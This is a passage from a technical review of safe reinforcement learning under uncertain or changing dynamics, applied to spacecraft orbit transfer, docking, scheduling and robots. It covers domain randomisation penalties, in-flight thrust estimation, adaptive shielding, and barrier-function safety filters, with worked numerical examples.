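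*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU, which optimises for the worst distribution over transition models, with a method that optimises for the worst single model. The worst-case method stayed within the safety budget in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU is equivalent to guarding against the worst reweighting of the transition models in its distribution, within limits set by the risk measure. As and colleagues say that it lacks formal safety guarantees. The two claims are compatible because the theorem covers errors in the probabilities assigned to the models, but not a real system that none of the models resembles.

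RAMU's percentages depend on the choice of coordinates, though not on the units. A spacecraft on the 7,000 km orbit moves about 450 km in 60 seconds. Altering that movement by 20% shifts the spacecraft by up to 90 km, while half a newton of thrust moves a one-tonne spacecraft less than a metre in the same time. The perturbation makes more sense in orbital elements. The size and shape of a point-mass orbit change only when the engine fires, so altering their change by 20% corresponds to changing the thrust by roughly 20%.

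### How SPiDR works

SPiDR keeps the averages of domain randomisation but adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree. Its name stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization". The theory behind it is the Wasserstein bound on the rise in cost described earlier, and the procedure has six steps:

1. Draw N contexts in which to collect data and, for each of them, another n contexts to serve as an ensemble.
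2. Let the policy choose an action a in state s, and simulate it in the data-collection context. This gives a reward, a cost c and a next state.
3. Simulate the same action from the same state in each of the n ensemble contexts, which gives n predictions of the next state.
4. Compute the variance of the predictions for each component of the state and add the variances up: υ(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s₁ⱼ, …, sₙⱼ).
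5. Record c + λυ as the cost of the step, where the designer sets λ, and continue from the next state found in step 2.
6. Train the policy on the recorded trajectories with any CMDP solver, using the original budget d.

If only thrust varies, all simulators predict the same motion for a coasting spacecraft, so the penalty is zero when coasting and largest at full thrust. In a test with a pole hinged to a cart, As and colleagues found a similar pattern. Disagreement between simulators generally grew with the size of the action and peaked near the upright position, where small differences in motion have large consequences.

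The policy doesn't need to observe everything that the penalty uses. In one test, the policy received only camera images while the simulator computed the variance for the penalty from the true state, and SPiDR still met the safety constraint.

### Results on robots and in simulation

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials per policy). The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and faster collisions incurred a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and each step with a joint beyond 75% of its limit angle incurred a cost of 1.

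On both machines, policies trained with domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but clearly violated it on the hardware, while SPiDR policies met it in both settings. SPiDR also earned more reward on the car, because the domain randomisation policies often drove past the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality, and SPiDR completed all ten trials without a fall. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a policy that falls in a quarter of trials would still complete ten without a fall about one time in eighteen.

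RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest. This result is weak evidence about risk measures in general, because RAMU trained with default settings in a single simulated environment, while SPiDR trained in many. As and colleagues think this difference is the main reason for the falls and suggest combining RAMU with domain randomisation.

Two simpler remedies failed on the car task. In simulation, the team widened the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomisation still produced unsafe policies. They also lowered the training budget to as little as zero and tested the resulting policies on the real car. Costs fell but stayed over the limit, partly because the solver could not find a policy that met a budget of zero even in simulation.

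In six simulated tasks, the target dynamics differed from training in ways that domain randomisation had not covered. For example, one test changed a pole length that had been fixed in training. SPiDR met the safety constraint in all six tasks, and domain randomisation violated it in every one. In the simulated car task, the training model left out tyre forces, and only SPiDR met the constraint. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four benchmark tasks that Queeney and Benosman had also used.

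The team varied the ensemble size from 1 to 128 on three of the tasks. With eight or more members, SPiDR kept the cost within budget on all three, and larger ensembles had little effect on the reward. With ensembles of up to 32, training took only slightly longer than with plain domain randomisation.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

SPiDR's main theorem guarantees that the method's solution keeps the real system within its cost budget if some policy meets the penalised constraint. The guarantee covers only expected discounted cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause rare disasters or late violations. Tangri and Calliess add that it applies to the training procedure, not to the individual policy an operator wants to deploy.

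The theorem also uses a different penalty from the one in the algorithm. Its penalty is proportional to the largest Wasserstein distance between any simulator and the real dynamics, while the algorithm uses λυ. To connect the two, As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest distance is at most

C₁υ + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

Here ε limits how far the real dynamics and each simulator may lie from the average of the randomised simulators. A larger ensemble shrinks the last two terms but not C₂ε. A large enough λ can offset all the extra terms, but only if the simulators disagree by some minimum amount for every state and action, which the proof assumes.

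This assumption fails for a coasting spacecraft when only thrust varies, because υ is then zero and no value of λ produces a penalty. If every simulator also treats the Earth as a point mass, the orbital plane stays fixed in all of them, whereas the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns the real one. SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators, so it cannot detect an error that they all share. The designer would have to include the bulge's effect in the simulators and vary its strength.

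The simulated car task also had a shared error, the missing tyre forces, but SPiDR still met the constraint. This is probably because the penalty led to slower driving, which reduces the effect of the tyres. In orbit transfer, coasting does not reduce the effect of the Earth's bulge.

The proof has two more limits when applied to orbital motion. It measures ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real next state is a single point and random thrust spreads the predictions over a continuous range. Noise in the model can fix this, and the paper argues that most real systems have some noise. The constants in the bound also grow with the number of possible states, so the bound is uninformative when positions and speeds are continuous.

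The choice of units also affects the penalty. Suppose the 1,000 kg spacecraft fires its 0.5 N engine for 60 seconds and the ensemble's thrust varies evenly within ±5%. The standard deviation of the predictions is about 2.6 cm in position and 0.9 mm/s in speed. With metres and metres per second, position contributes 99.9% of υ. If the programmer measures position in kilometres but keeps speed in metres per second, speed contributes 99.9% and the total is about 900 times smaller, so the same λ would give almost no penalty.

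Physical scaling makes υ equal for dynamically similar spacecraft, so a λ chosen for one also suits the other. A designer could still weight errors in position and speed differently, according to how each affects future cost, because scaling doesn't determine their relative importance.

The experiments by As and colleagues give some direct support for the approximation. In all six simulated tasks, the average of λυ exceeded the difference in cost between training and test, although the two were nearly equal for the walking humanoid.

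### The price of caution

Adding a penalty to the cost leaves fewer policies within budget. Some of the excluded policies are safe in reality but pass through states where the simulators' predictions differ. SPiDR's penalty also does not depend on how close a state is to a limit. If the simulators' predictions differ by the same amount, a burn with uncertain thrust gets the same penalty just above the minimum altitude as it does thousands of kilometres higher.

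As and colleagues recommend starting with a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the highest cost of a single step. The engineer then lowers λ on the real system until the measured cost approaches the budget. For the car, they tried values from 45 to 65, and at 45 it stayed within budget and still reached the goal. The first deployment is safe only if the starting λ is large enough, and the later improvements from lowering it are not zero-shot because they use real trials.

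The example of an arbitrarily small simulator error shows how narrow the choice of λ can be. The more rewarding action costs exactly the budget of 50.49 in simulation but more in reality. The cautious action costs 49.50 in simulation and 50.49 in reality, so the only safe policy is to choose it every time. The two possible next states are one unit apart and about equally likely, so the variance is about 0.25. If λ is below 3.96, the penalised budget still allows the rewarding action on some flights, and the real cost exceeds the limit. If λ is any higher than 3.96, no policy qualifies, because even the cautious action exceeds the penalised budget. Most problems are less extreme because their safe policies have some margin.

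When Tangri and Calliess tested SPiDR on three simulated benchmarks, the recommended starting values of λ were 7 for Half-Cheetah, 0.66 for a navigation task and 120 for a small gridworld. No policy could meet the budget on the gridworld with λ at 120, and in that case the CRPO solver only lowers the penalised cost and never improves the reward. After trial runs in the target environments, they chose 0.1, 0.1 and 5, respectively. SPiDR stayed safe with these values but earned less reward than their own method, which tests each new policy against data from the target system before deployment. Their method used up to ten million steps of target data, while SPiDR used target data only in the tuning runs.

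As and colleagues reply that the loss of performance was small in their experiments. SPiDR matched or beat domain randomisation on both robots and came close to the best reward achievable in the target dynamics in several simulated tasks. However, their theorem doesn't bound the loss, which could be larger in a low-thrust transfer. The spacecraft has to fire its engine for months to reach the target orbit, so it can't avoid uncertain thrust the way a car can avoid uncertain dynamics by slowing down.

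### Training satellites for worn batteries and stronger torques

*Improving Robustness of Autonomous Spacecraft Scheduling Using Curriculum Learning* (Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub, 2025) tests training over a range of conditions on spacecraft scheduling rather than orbit transfer. Every three minutes, a policy chooses whether an Earth-observing satellite should scan the ground, charge its battery, send data down or slow its reaction wheels, which turn the satellite and speed up as they absorb outside torques. The satellite fails if its battery runs out or a wheel exceeds its maximum speed. Training subtracts 1 from the reward for a failure, as much as a perfect episode of scanning can earn, instead of imposing a separate safety constraint.

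They compared domain randomisation with three curricula, which control the difficulty of training over time. One kept the satellite degraded throughout, another started with a normal satellite and made conditions harder, and the third started with a degraded satellite and made conditions easier. Harder conditions meant less battery capacity and, in some versions, a stronger external torque. They trained 114 policies and tested each on episodes of up to 355 orbits, or about 23 days.

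In the degraded test, the satellite had half its battery capacity, solar panels that were 25% less efficient and three times the normal torque. Policies trained on short episodes under normal conditions failed in more than 40% of the longest runs. Training on the best curriculum, which grew steadily harder, brought the failure rate below 10%. Part of that improvement came from making training episodes five times longer, which alone more than halved the failure rate in some cases. The harshest training conditions included a 60% loss of battery capacity and either six or eight times the normal torque (the text and the figure labels differ).

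When only battery capacity varied in training, most of the remaining failures came from the wheels, except under the curriculum that grew easier. Also varying torque slightly increased failures under that curriculum, but reduced them under the other two curricula and domain randomisation. Starting episodes from a wider range of battery levels and wheel speeds also made policies safer, but those policies collected less reward, and Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub call them overly conservative. Every training setup still led to at least one failure in the longest tests.

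Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub then gave one policy to five satellites with different batteries and torques. On one satellite, battery capacity fell from 100% to 40% during the run while the torque rose tenfold. The best curriculum policy failed much less often than the best policy trained under normal conditions. But its inputs include only the fraction of charge left, not the battery's capacity or the outside torque, so it can't directly distinguish a worn satellite from a new one. They suggest estimating battery health and torque on board and adding the estimates to the policy's inputs.

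## Estimating changed parameters during operation

Onboard software can also work out in flight which parameters have changed. A single robust policy has to allow for the weakest engine in its training distribution, even when the spacecraft's engine is healthy. A policy that receives an estimate of the actual thrust can be less cautious when the engine is healthy. But the estimate takes time to form, and the spacecraft has to stay within its limits in the meantime.

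### Fitting thrust to measured acceleration

The simplest method fits one unknown number by least squares. Gravity pulls equally on an accelerometer and the spacecraft around it, so in a vacuum the instrument registers only the engine. Let uᵢ be the throttle setting in minute i, between 0 and 1, and aᵢ the average acceleration measured in that minute. If the mass m is known and the maximum thrust T is not, aᵢ should equal uᵢT/m plus noise. The value of T that minimises the squared errors is

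T̂ = m Σ uᵢaᵢ / Σ uᵢ²,

with a standard error of mσ/√(Σ uᵢ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

In this example, the 1,000 kg spacecraft's 0.5 N engine has weakened to 0.475 N, and σ is 5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s², a tenth of the acceleration at the original full thrust. At throttle settings of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for one minute each, the accelerometer readings are 5.1, 4.5, 2.2 and 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ m/s². The two sums are 10.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.25, so T̂ is 0.476 N. This is close to the true thrust, but the standard error is 0.033 N, so the engine could also be healthy. After 16 minutes at full throttle, the standard error is 0.0125 N, half the size of the loss. After 100 minutes, or about one revolution, it is 0.005 N.

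The coasting minute added nothing to this fit, and the half-throttle minute counted only a quarter as much as a minute at full throttle. Coasting becomes useful if there is drag. At low altitude, a drag acceleration of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s² opposite the thrust is indistinguishable from a 5% weaker engine at full throttle. Adding a constant term to the fit separates drag from engine weakness, but only if the throttle varies.

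Measured acceleration gives only the thrust-to-mass ratio T/m, so it can't distinguish a heavier spacecraft from a weaker engine. That ratio is enough to compute α, the thrust-to-gravity ratio used by a policy in dimensionless variables.

The fit also assumes that T is constant. If the engine ran at 0.5 N for 100 minutes and then weakened, a fit to all the data 16 minutes later would give about 0.497 N. A fit to only the latest 16 minutes would show the whole loss, but its standard error at full thrust would never fall below 0.0125 N.

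### Recurrent policies trained over many contexts

A recurrent network can learn to make this kind of estimate implicitly. It carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next, so its commands can depend on how the spacecraft responded to earlier commands. If the physical parameters change between training episodes, the network can get more reward by using the hidden state to adapt to the current parameters, which is a form of meta-reinforcement learning. The weights stay fixed in flight, so the network adapts only through its hidden state.

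*Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Proximity Operations Guidance and Control in Cislunar Space* (Fereoli, Schaub and Di Lizia, 2025) traces the idea of training recurrent networks to learn in this way to work by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell in 2001. From 2019, Gaudet, Linares and others used it for planetary landing and flight close to asteroids, and Federici and others used it for rendezvous and interplanetary trajectories. In these studies, recurrent policies performed better than ordinary ones under actuator failures and unmodelled dynamics.

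Fereoli and colleagues trained a recurrent policy to dock the 21-tonne Orion spacecraft with the planned Lunar Gateway station. Orion starts 200 m away and has at most 100 seconds to dock. It has to stay within a corridor with a half-angle of 20 degrees and arrive within 1 m of the port at less than 0.1 m/s. In each training episode, the simulator either halved the thrust along one of three axes or left the engines healthy, with equal probability for all four cases. The policy's 18 inputs include its previous action and reward, so its hidden state can track the effects of earlier commands.

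For comparison, they trained a feedforward network, which has no hidden state, in the same environment. The table gives averages over 500 test flights, with an optimal-control solution as a reference. The reference flights had no engine failures or random disturbances.

| Controller | Flights meeting all requirements | Delta-v | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent policy | 100% | 12.0 m/s | 83 s |
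| Feedforward policy | 100% | 18.7 m/s | 62 s |
| Optimal control | Not reported | 11.2 m/s | 77 s |

The policy with memory therefore used less fuel but was not measurably safer. Neither policy failed in 500 flights, though either could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.6%. Memory may not explain all of the fuel difference, because some of the feedforward policy's extra delta-v may come from flying faster, and the recurrent network had six times as many parameters. From an example flight, Fereoli and colleagues note that the recurrent policy had learned to use only half the maximum thrust. Keeping thrust in reserve protects against the engine losing half its thrust, even if the policy never identifies the fault.

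The tested engine failures were also the ones from training. In another 500 flights, the recurrent policy met every requirement with the Sun's gravity and the pressure of sunlight added, two forces that were absent in training. This was a mild test. The Sun's pull on two spacecraft 200 m apart differs by only about 10⁻¹¹ m/s², while Orion's engines can accelerate it by more than 1 m/s². The feedforward policy was not tested with these forces.

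### Adaptive shielding

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use an explicit estimate to check each action before the system carries it out. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of basis functions:

ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a).

The basis functions g are neural networks, trained beforehand on 1,000 episodes with varied physical parameters. They stay fixed during operation, while the software fits the coefficients b to recent transitions by least squares. This generalises the thrust example, where the only coefficient was T. With a few basis functions, the fit requires inverting only a small matrix. The coefficients describe the current dynamics, although they have no names such as "mass" or "friction", and the policy receives them as extra inputs.

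Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a margin for the next one. To cover the next error with probability 1 − δ, it sets the margin Γ to the q-th smallest of the t past errors, where q is (t + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 100 past errors and δ = 0.02, Γ is the 99th smallest. The shield uses an adaptive version that adjusts the threshold over time.

When the robot comes close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts where each one leads. An action's score is its predicted clearance minus 2Γ, because both the robot's position and the obstacle's may be wrong by Γ. The shield picks at random among the best actions with positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score. Unlike a control barrier function, the shield doesn't require a separate safety certificate that holds for every hidden parameter.

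The main theorem bounds the cost rate, which is the long-run fraction of steps that break a limit:

cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here ε̄ is the long-run fraction of steps on which no action has a positive score. If at least one action has a positive score, a violation requires a prediction error larger than Γ, which has probability at most δ. Otherwise, the proof treats a violation as certain. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.01, the bound is just under 3%. A poor model has large errors and therefore a wide margin, which leaves fewer actions with positive scores and raises ε̄. The theorem does not give the size of ε̄.

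Kwon and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots with four tasks each. In training, they scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 and added more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training objective that discourages costly actions, gave consistently good trade-offs between return and cost in these unseen conditions. Although the competing methods were given the true parameters, those with similarly low costs earned less reward. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute than without the method.

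The numerical results from training are less clear. The underlying algorithm broke a limit on 0.6% to 2.5% of steps, depending on the task. Adding the full method lowered this rate in seven of the eight tasks when the shield sampled 50 actions, but in only two when it sampled 20. Each setting had three training runs, so much of this variation could be noise. Kwon and colleagues blame random sampling and large prediction errors. All policies trained with a cost limit of zero, yet a rate of 2% means 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

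A spacecraft would need a different measure of clearance, because the shield checks only one or two steps ahead and a spacecraft can cross the altitude limit half a revolution after a burn. A designer could replace the current altitude with the lowest altitude on the orbit that each action would produce.

### Conformal margins when the dynamics drift

Standard conformal prediction assumes that past and future errors are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails in control even when the physics is constant, because the system moves through different states over time. Kwon and colleagues use adaptive conformal prediction for this reason, but they keep the hidden parameters fixed within each episode, and their theorem assumes the coverage of 1 − δ.

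If an engine suddenly loses 5% of its thrust, past prediction errors become a poor basis for estimating new ones. At full throttle, the velocity prediction for a one-minute step is off by an extra 1.5 mm/s. If all earlier errors were smaller than the new ones, an ordinary margin computed from the last 100 errors with δ = 0.02 reaches the smallest new error only after two failed predictions. With a record of 1,000 errors and no forgetting, this takes 20 failed predictions. Refitting the model's coefficients would eventually shrink the errors again, but this also needs data from after the fault.

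The adaptive version keeps the long-run share of failed predictions near its target, but the failures can cluster. A 2% target permits 200 failures over 10,000 steps, and they could all come right after a fault. Slow wear is much easier to handle because an engine that weakens by 5% over 30 days weakens by only about 0.01% in 100 minutes.

Coverage over all steps can also hide errors in the few steps that matter. If a spacecraft fires its engine on 1% of steps and coasts on the rest, the model could mispredict every burn and still achieve 98% coverage. A margin based mostly on coasting may therefore be far too small for the next burn. One remedy is to keep separate error records for coasting and thrusting, although each record then contains less data.

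### Violations before the estimate is ready

The main objection to adaptation is that the system may break a limit before it has identified the change. Adaptive shielding, for example, applies no conformal margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects errors. Estimating an unknown parameter also requires actions that reveal it, which may be dangerous.

How serious this is depends on the fault. In the 16 minutes it took to detect a 5% loss of thrust in our example, the spacecraft falls only 0.024 m/s short of its planned velocity change. This shifts the opposite side of a 7,000 km orbit by less than 100 m, so a policy with a few kilometres of clearance has time to adapt. A chemical engine's much higher thrust would make the error grow faster, but it would also let the same accelerometer detect a 5% error within seconds.

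The objection is stronger when a spacecraft can only learn about a hazard by approaching it. For example, it has to fly through the upper atmosphere at a given altitude to measure the density there. Timing can cause the same difficulty. If an engine degrades during a long coast, the spacecraft can't detect the change until the next burn, which may be the one needed to avoid a collision.

One response is to start cautiously. Operators of Mars orbiters that slow down by drag lower the orbit in small steps, measuring the air before going deeper. An engine should likewise be tested far from any limit, but the throttle need not be low. The information in the least-squares fit grows with the square of the throttle, u², times the duration, while the velocity change grows only with u times the duration. Sixteen minutes at full throttle change the velocity by 0.48 m/s. At a tenth of full throttle,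 the same precision takes 1,600 minutes and changes the velocity by 4.8 m/s. Two eight-minute burns at full throttle in opposite directions would be better than one long burn, because they provide the same total information and their velocity changes nearly cancel.

**A tube around a planned path** protects the spacecraft before any parameters have been estimated. *ADAPT*, the method by Harrison and colleagues, simulates a flight of the trained policy and tracks it with an MPC controller. The controller minimises the squared deviations from the planned states and actions over a short horizon. The tube at each step is the set of states from which this minimum stays below a fixed value. The proof that the spacecraft stays inside the tube needs bounds on both the error of the controller's simpler model and the mismatch between simulator and target. If those bounds hold and the whole tube stays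 within a limit, the spacecraft does too. In tests with two simulated systems and four kinds of disturbance, *ADAPT* earned 50% to 300% more reward than the policy alone.

*ADAPT* doesn't estimate the changed parameters, so the tube has to allow for the full uncertainty throughout the flight. An estimator could reduce that uncertainty. If thrust may be wrong by 5%, the bound on the unexplained acceleration at full throttle is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². After 100 minutes of measurements, two standard errors correspond to 1 × 10⁻⁵ m/s². A planner could then recompute a thinner tube and let the spacecraft fly closer to a limit, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the estimate.

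**A fallback policy** can take over when the parameter estimate is too uncertain. It has to be safe while the true parameters are unknown, so it needs the kind of robust training described in the previous section. It also has to take over while a safe recovery is still possible.

### Updating an estimate or the network's weights

All the policies so far in this section keep their weights fixed in flight. Updating an estimate only changes an input to a fixed function, so engineers can test that function beforehand with correct and incorrect estimates. Software can also reject an implausible estimate, such as a thrust of 0.7 N for a 0.5 N engine. Engineers can test a recurrent policy the same way, but its hidden state has no physical units, so software cannot apply a similar range check to it. Updating the weights in flight, however, replaces the tested policy with a new one.

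Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose a way to continue learning safely in the target system. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from simulation or recorded data and keeps it as a fallback. A second policy learns to earn more reward. Before each action a of the learning policy, the algorithm checks whether

c_past + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

Here c_past is the discounted cost so far, d is the budget, and Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the system takes action a and the fallback policy controls it from then on. If the condition fails, the fallback policy acts instead. For example, with a budget of 1, a past cost of 0.4 and no discounting, the learning policy may act if the forecast is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6.

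The forecast comes from several neural networks that learn the dynamics from data, and it adds a penalty where their predictions disagree. The learning policy trains in simulated episodes from the same model. An episode ends whenever the fallback would take over, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would get. This encourages the policy to find better routes that don't trigger the fallback. A bonus for visiting uncertain states helps it collect data that make later forecasts less pessimistic.

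Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe for every model consistent with the initial knowledge and that the learned model's uncertainty range contains the true dynamics. In five simulated tasks, the fallback policies came from SPiDR and the target dynamics differed from those in training. One task changed an actuator's strength, and another added tyre forces. SOOPER was the only method to meet the constraints in all five tasks throughout learning. On a real remote-controlled car, it roughly doubled the initial policy's reward while staying within budget in all five training runs.

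These results don't carry over directly to a single orbit transfer. SOOPER updates its model and policy between episodes that each begin with a reset, but a spacecraft flies the transfer only once. Wendl and colleagues leave learning from one continuous trajectory as an open problem. The theory also assumes that the unknown dynamics stay the same throughout learning. It keeps only models that agree with all the data so far, so it could rule out the true dynamics after an engine fault.

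*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared eight algorithms on three benchmarks and found that none handled repeated changes well. In one benchmark, Half-Cheetah loses a leg, gets it back and later loses the other, while its speed limit stays the same. The aim is to keep learning without breaking the limit or forgetting how to run in earlier conditions. The table shows four of the algorithms. Forgetting is the loss of reward on returning to an earlier condition, relative to the range of rewards.

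| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safety term | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO, a safe learning method | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO with weight protection | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
| Weight protection and a cost penalty | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |

Weight protection, or elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier conditions. By itself, it preserves whatever the policy learned, including unsafe behaviour. Combining it with a cost penalty in the reward gave the lowest average cost here, although the cost varied widely between runs. On a harder benchmark, where a robot arm must work around a coffee mug without tipping it, this combination succeeded in 14% of attempts, compared with 85% for CPO.

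In the learning curves that Coursey and colleagues examined, violations rose just after each change even though the safety limit stayed the same. With the robot arm, CPO's violations jumped again when the algorithm returned to a task it had already learned. The researchers penalised violations but allowed them, and they gave the algorithms the timing of each change. A spacecraft would have to detect the change itself, and a single violation could end the mission.

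## Safety filters and certificates when the model changes

A safety filter checks every action before it reaches the actuators. The policy proposes an action, a model of the physics predicts its effect, and a small optimisation returns the nearest action that the model predicts to be safe. The policy can be any function, including a network that nobody has tested in the target dynamics. If the model is accurate, safety doesn't depend on how well the policy transfers, but the model can be wrong for the same reasons as the simulator.

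### The barrier condition

Most of the filters in this section solve the same kind of problem at every time step:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to the actuator limits and a safety condition on u.

If the conditions are linear in u, this is a quadratic program (QP), which a small computer can solve in milliseconds. An action that already meets the conditions passes through unchanged.

The safety condition usually comes from a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter accepts an action only if

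dh/dt ≥ −k h,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so a system that starts with h ≥ 0 stays there. For this to work, every state with h ≥ 0 must have at least one action that satisfies the condition and that the actuators can deliver. A function without this property is not a valid barrier function.

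### A braking approach

Suppose a 1,000 kg spacecraft flies straight at a space station and can brake with 20 N of thrust, which slows it by 0.02 m/s² at most. Its distance is d, its closing speed is v and its deceleration is u. The obvious choice, h = d, doesn't work, because its rate of change is −v whatever the engine does, so the condition can't tell a good action from a bad one. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

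h = d − v²/(2b),

where b is the deceleration the filter assumes to be available, here 0.02 m/s². Since d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate −u,

dh/dt = −v + (v/b)u = v(u/b − 1),

and the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − kh/v).

If k is 0.1 per second and the speed is 2 m/s, then h is 100 m at a distance of 200 m. The right-hand side is negative there, so the policy may coast. At 120 m the right-hand side is zero, and closer than that the filter requires some braking. At h = 0 it requires 0.02 m/s², the engine's maximum.

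Now suppose the engine delivers only 95% of the commanded thrust and the filter still assumes 100%. The policy never brakes, so all the braking comes from the filter. Once the spacecraft is about 93 m from the station, even full braking can't stop it in time, but the filter still computes a positive h and commands only three quarters of full thrust. It first commands full thrust some 20 seconds later, at about 60 m and 1.55 m/s. The spacecraft then needs 63 m to stop, so it hits the station at 0.35 m/s. Fereoli and colleagues required contact at less than 0.1 m/s in their Orion docking study.

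The filter detects a problem only once h is negative, when the condition requires more than full thrust and the QP has no solution. For about 20 seconds before that, it accepts states from which the spacecraft can no longer stop.

Small errors in thrust matter here because a spacecraft that starts full braking at h = 0 with a fraction ε of its thrust missing arrives at √ε times the speed it had when braking began. Losing 5% of thrust leaves 22% of that speed, and losing 1% leaves 10%.

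### Margins for a bounded model error

A margin restores the guarantee if the designer can bound the error. Suppose the real dynamics are dx/dt = f(x, u) + e, where f is the filter's model and the error e is never larger than e_max. By the chain rule,

dh/dt = ∇h · f(x, u) + ∇h · e,

and the last term can't be lower than −|∇h| e_max. It is therefore enough to require

∇h · f(x, u) − |∇h| e_max ≥ −k h.

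In the braking example, the error affects only the acceleration, and e_max is 5% of 0.02, or 0.001 m/s². An error of that size can lower dh/dt by (v/b) e_max, so the condition becomes

u ≥ b + e_max − khb/v.

At h = 0, the filter requires a braking deceleration of b + e_max. If b stays at 0.02 m/s², this is 0.021 m/s², more than the engine can deliver at full thrust. The designer therefore also has to lower b to 0.019 m/s² to leave enough thrust for the margin. This increases the assumed stopping distance at 2 m/s from 100 to 105 m and lowers the highest speed the filter allows at a given distance, √(2bd), by 2.5%.

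That is a small loss of performance when the engine is healthy, but it grows with the uncertainty. Covering the loss of half the thrust, as in the Orion study, requires halving b. This doubles stopping distances and cuts permitted speeds by 29%, even on flights where nothing is wrong.

Ong and Ames (2023), in *Intermittent Safety Filters for Event-Triggered Safety Maneuvers*, apply the same margin to a satellite orbiting the asteroid Itokawa. The satellite must stay between 1.6R and 2.4R from the asteroid's centre, where R is the asteroid's mean radius, so the barrier function is h = (0.4R)² − (r − 2R)². The model treats the asteroid as a point mass, and e_max accounts for the effect of its irregular shape on gravity. The satellite coasts until the barrier condition is about to fail, then fires its thrusters briefly. Each burn must leave the condition satisfied with an amount c to spare.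 If the state moves at a speed of at most B under the model, and the spare amount changes by at most L per unit of movement, the satellite can coast for at least c/(L(B + e_max)) before the next burn. A larger model error therefore shortens the guaranteed coasting time.

Digital control also needs a margin, because the thrusters hold each command until the next update. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Non-greedy Control Barrier Functions* (Wijayatunga, Linares and Armellin, 2026) uses a margin of the form l·T·Δ, where T is the time between updates, Δ is the state's highest possible speed of change, and l bounds how much the safety condition changes per unit of movement. The state can move by at most TΔ between updates, so less frequent updates require a larger margin. The paper computes l and Δ from local polynomial approximations, which is fast but not strictly rigorous, because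 the approximations leave out higher-order terms.

If the error comes from a few uncertain parameters, a designer can avoid a single worst-case bound. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network as one certificate for a whole parameter set. The network's output must be low in safe states, high in unsafe ones, and falling along the flight, so it certifies both safety and progress towards the goal. At each step, the controller solves the QP for one action that makes the output fall fast enough at every corner of the parameter set. If the dynamics are linear in the parameters, that action also works for all parameter values between the corners, because the rate of fall there is a weighted average of the rates at the corners. Thrust meets this condition directly, and mass meets it if its reciprocal is used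 as the parameter.

The controller from Dawson and colleagues stayed safe in every simulated satellite rendezvous, while two versions of robust MPC stayed safe in 39% and 15% of them. The MPC used a linearised model and followed a reference path, so it was not a strong baseline. The results list the number of parameter scenarios for every task except the rendezvous. The certificate does not fully prove safety, because training enforced its condition only at sampled states, and Dawson and colleagues found small violations in a sparse part of the state space. Their QP can also relax the safety condition, at a penalty, when it would otherwise have no solution.

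### Keeping a telescope away from the Sun

Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, compared the same policy with and without a filter. The policy turns a spacecraft to a new orientation, and the spacecraft's telescope must never point inside a cone around a bright object such as the Sun. They first trained the policy without any forbidden cone, then added cones with half-angles of 15 to 30 degrees across the shortest path and a reward penalty that grew steeply near a cone's edge.

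Their barrier function has the same form as the one in the braking example. It combines the distance to the cone, measured as a difference of cosines, with the stopping distance at the current rate of turn. The constant b again stands for the assumed deceleration. The table shows the results of 10,000 simulated turns per controller.

| Controller | Entered the cone | Did not settle | Mean settling time |
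|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 2.66% | 0.32% | 27.8 s |
| With filter, b = 0.0025 | 0% | 0.22% | 28.5 s |
| With filter, b = 0.0001 | 0% | 0.70% | 37.2 s |

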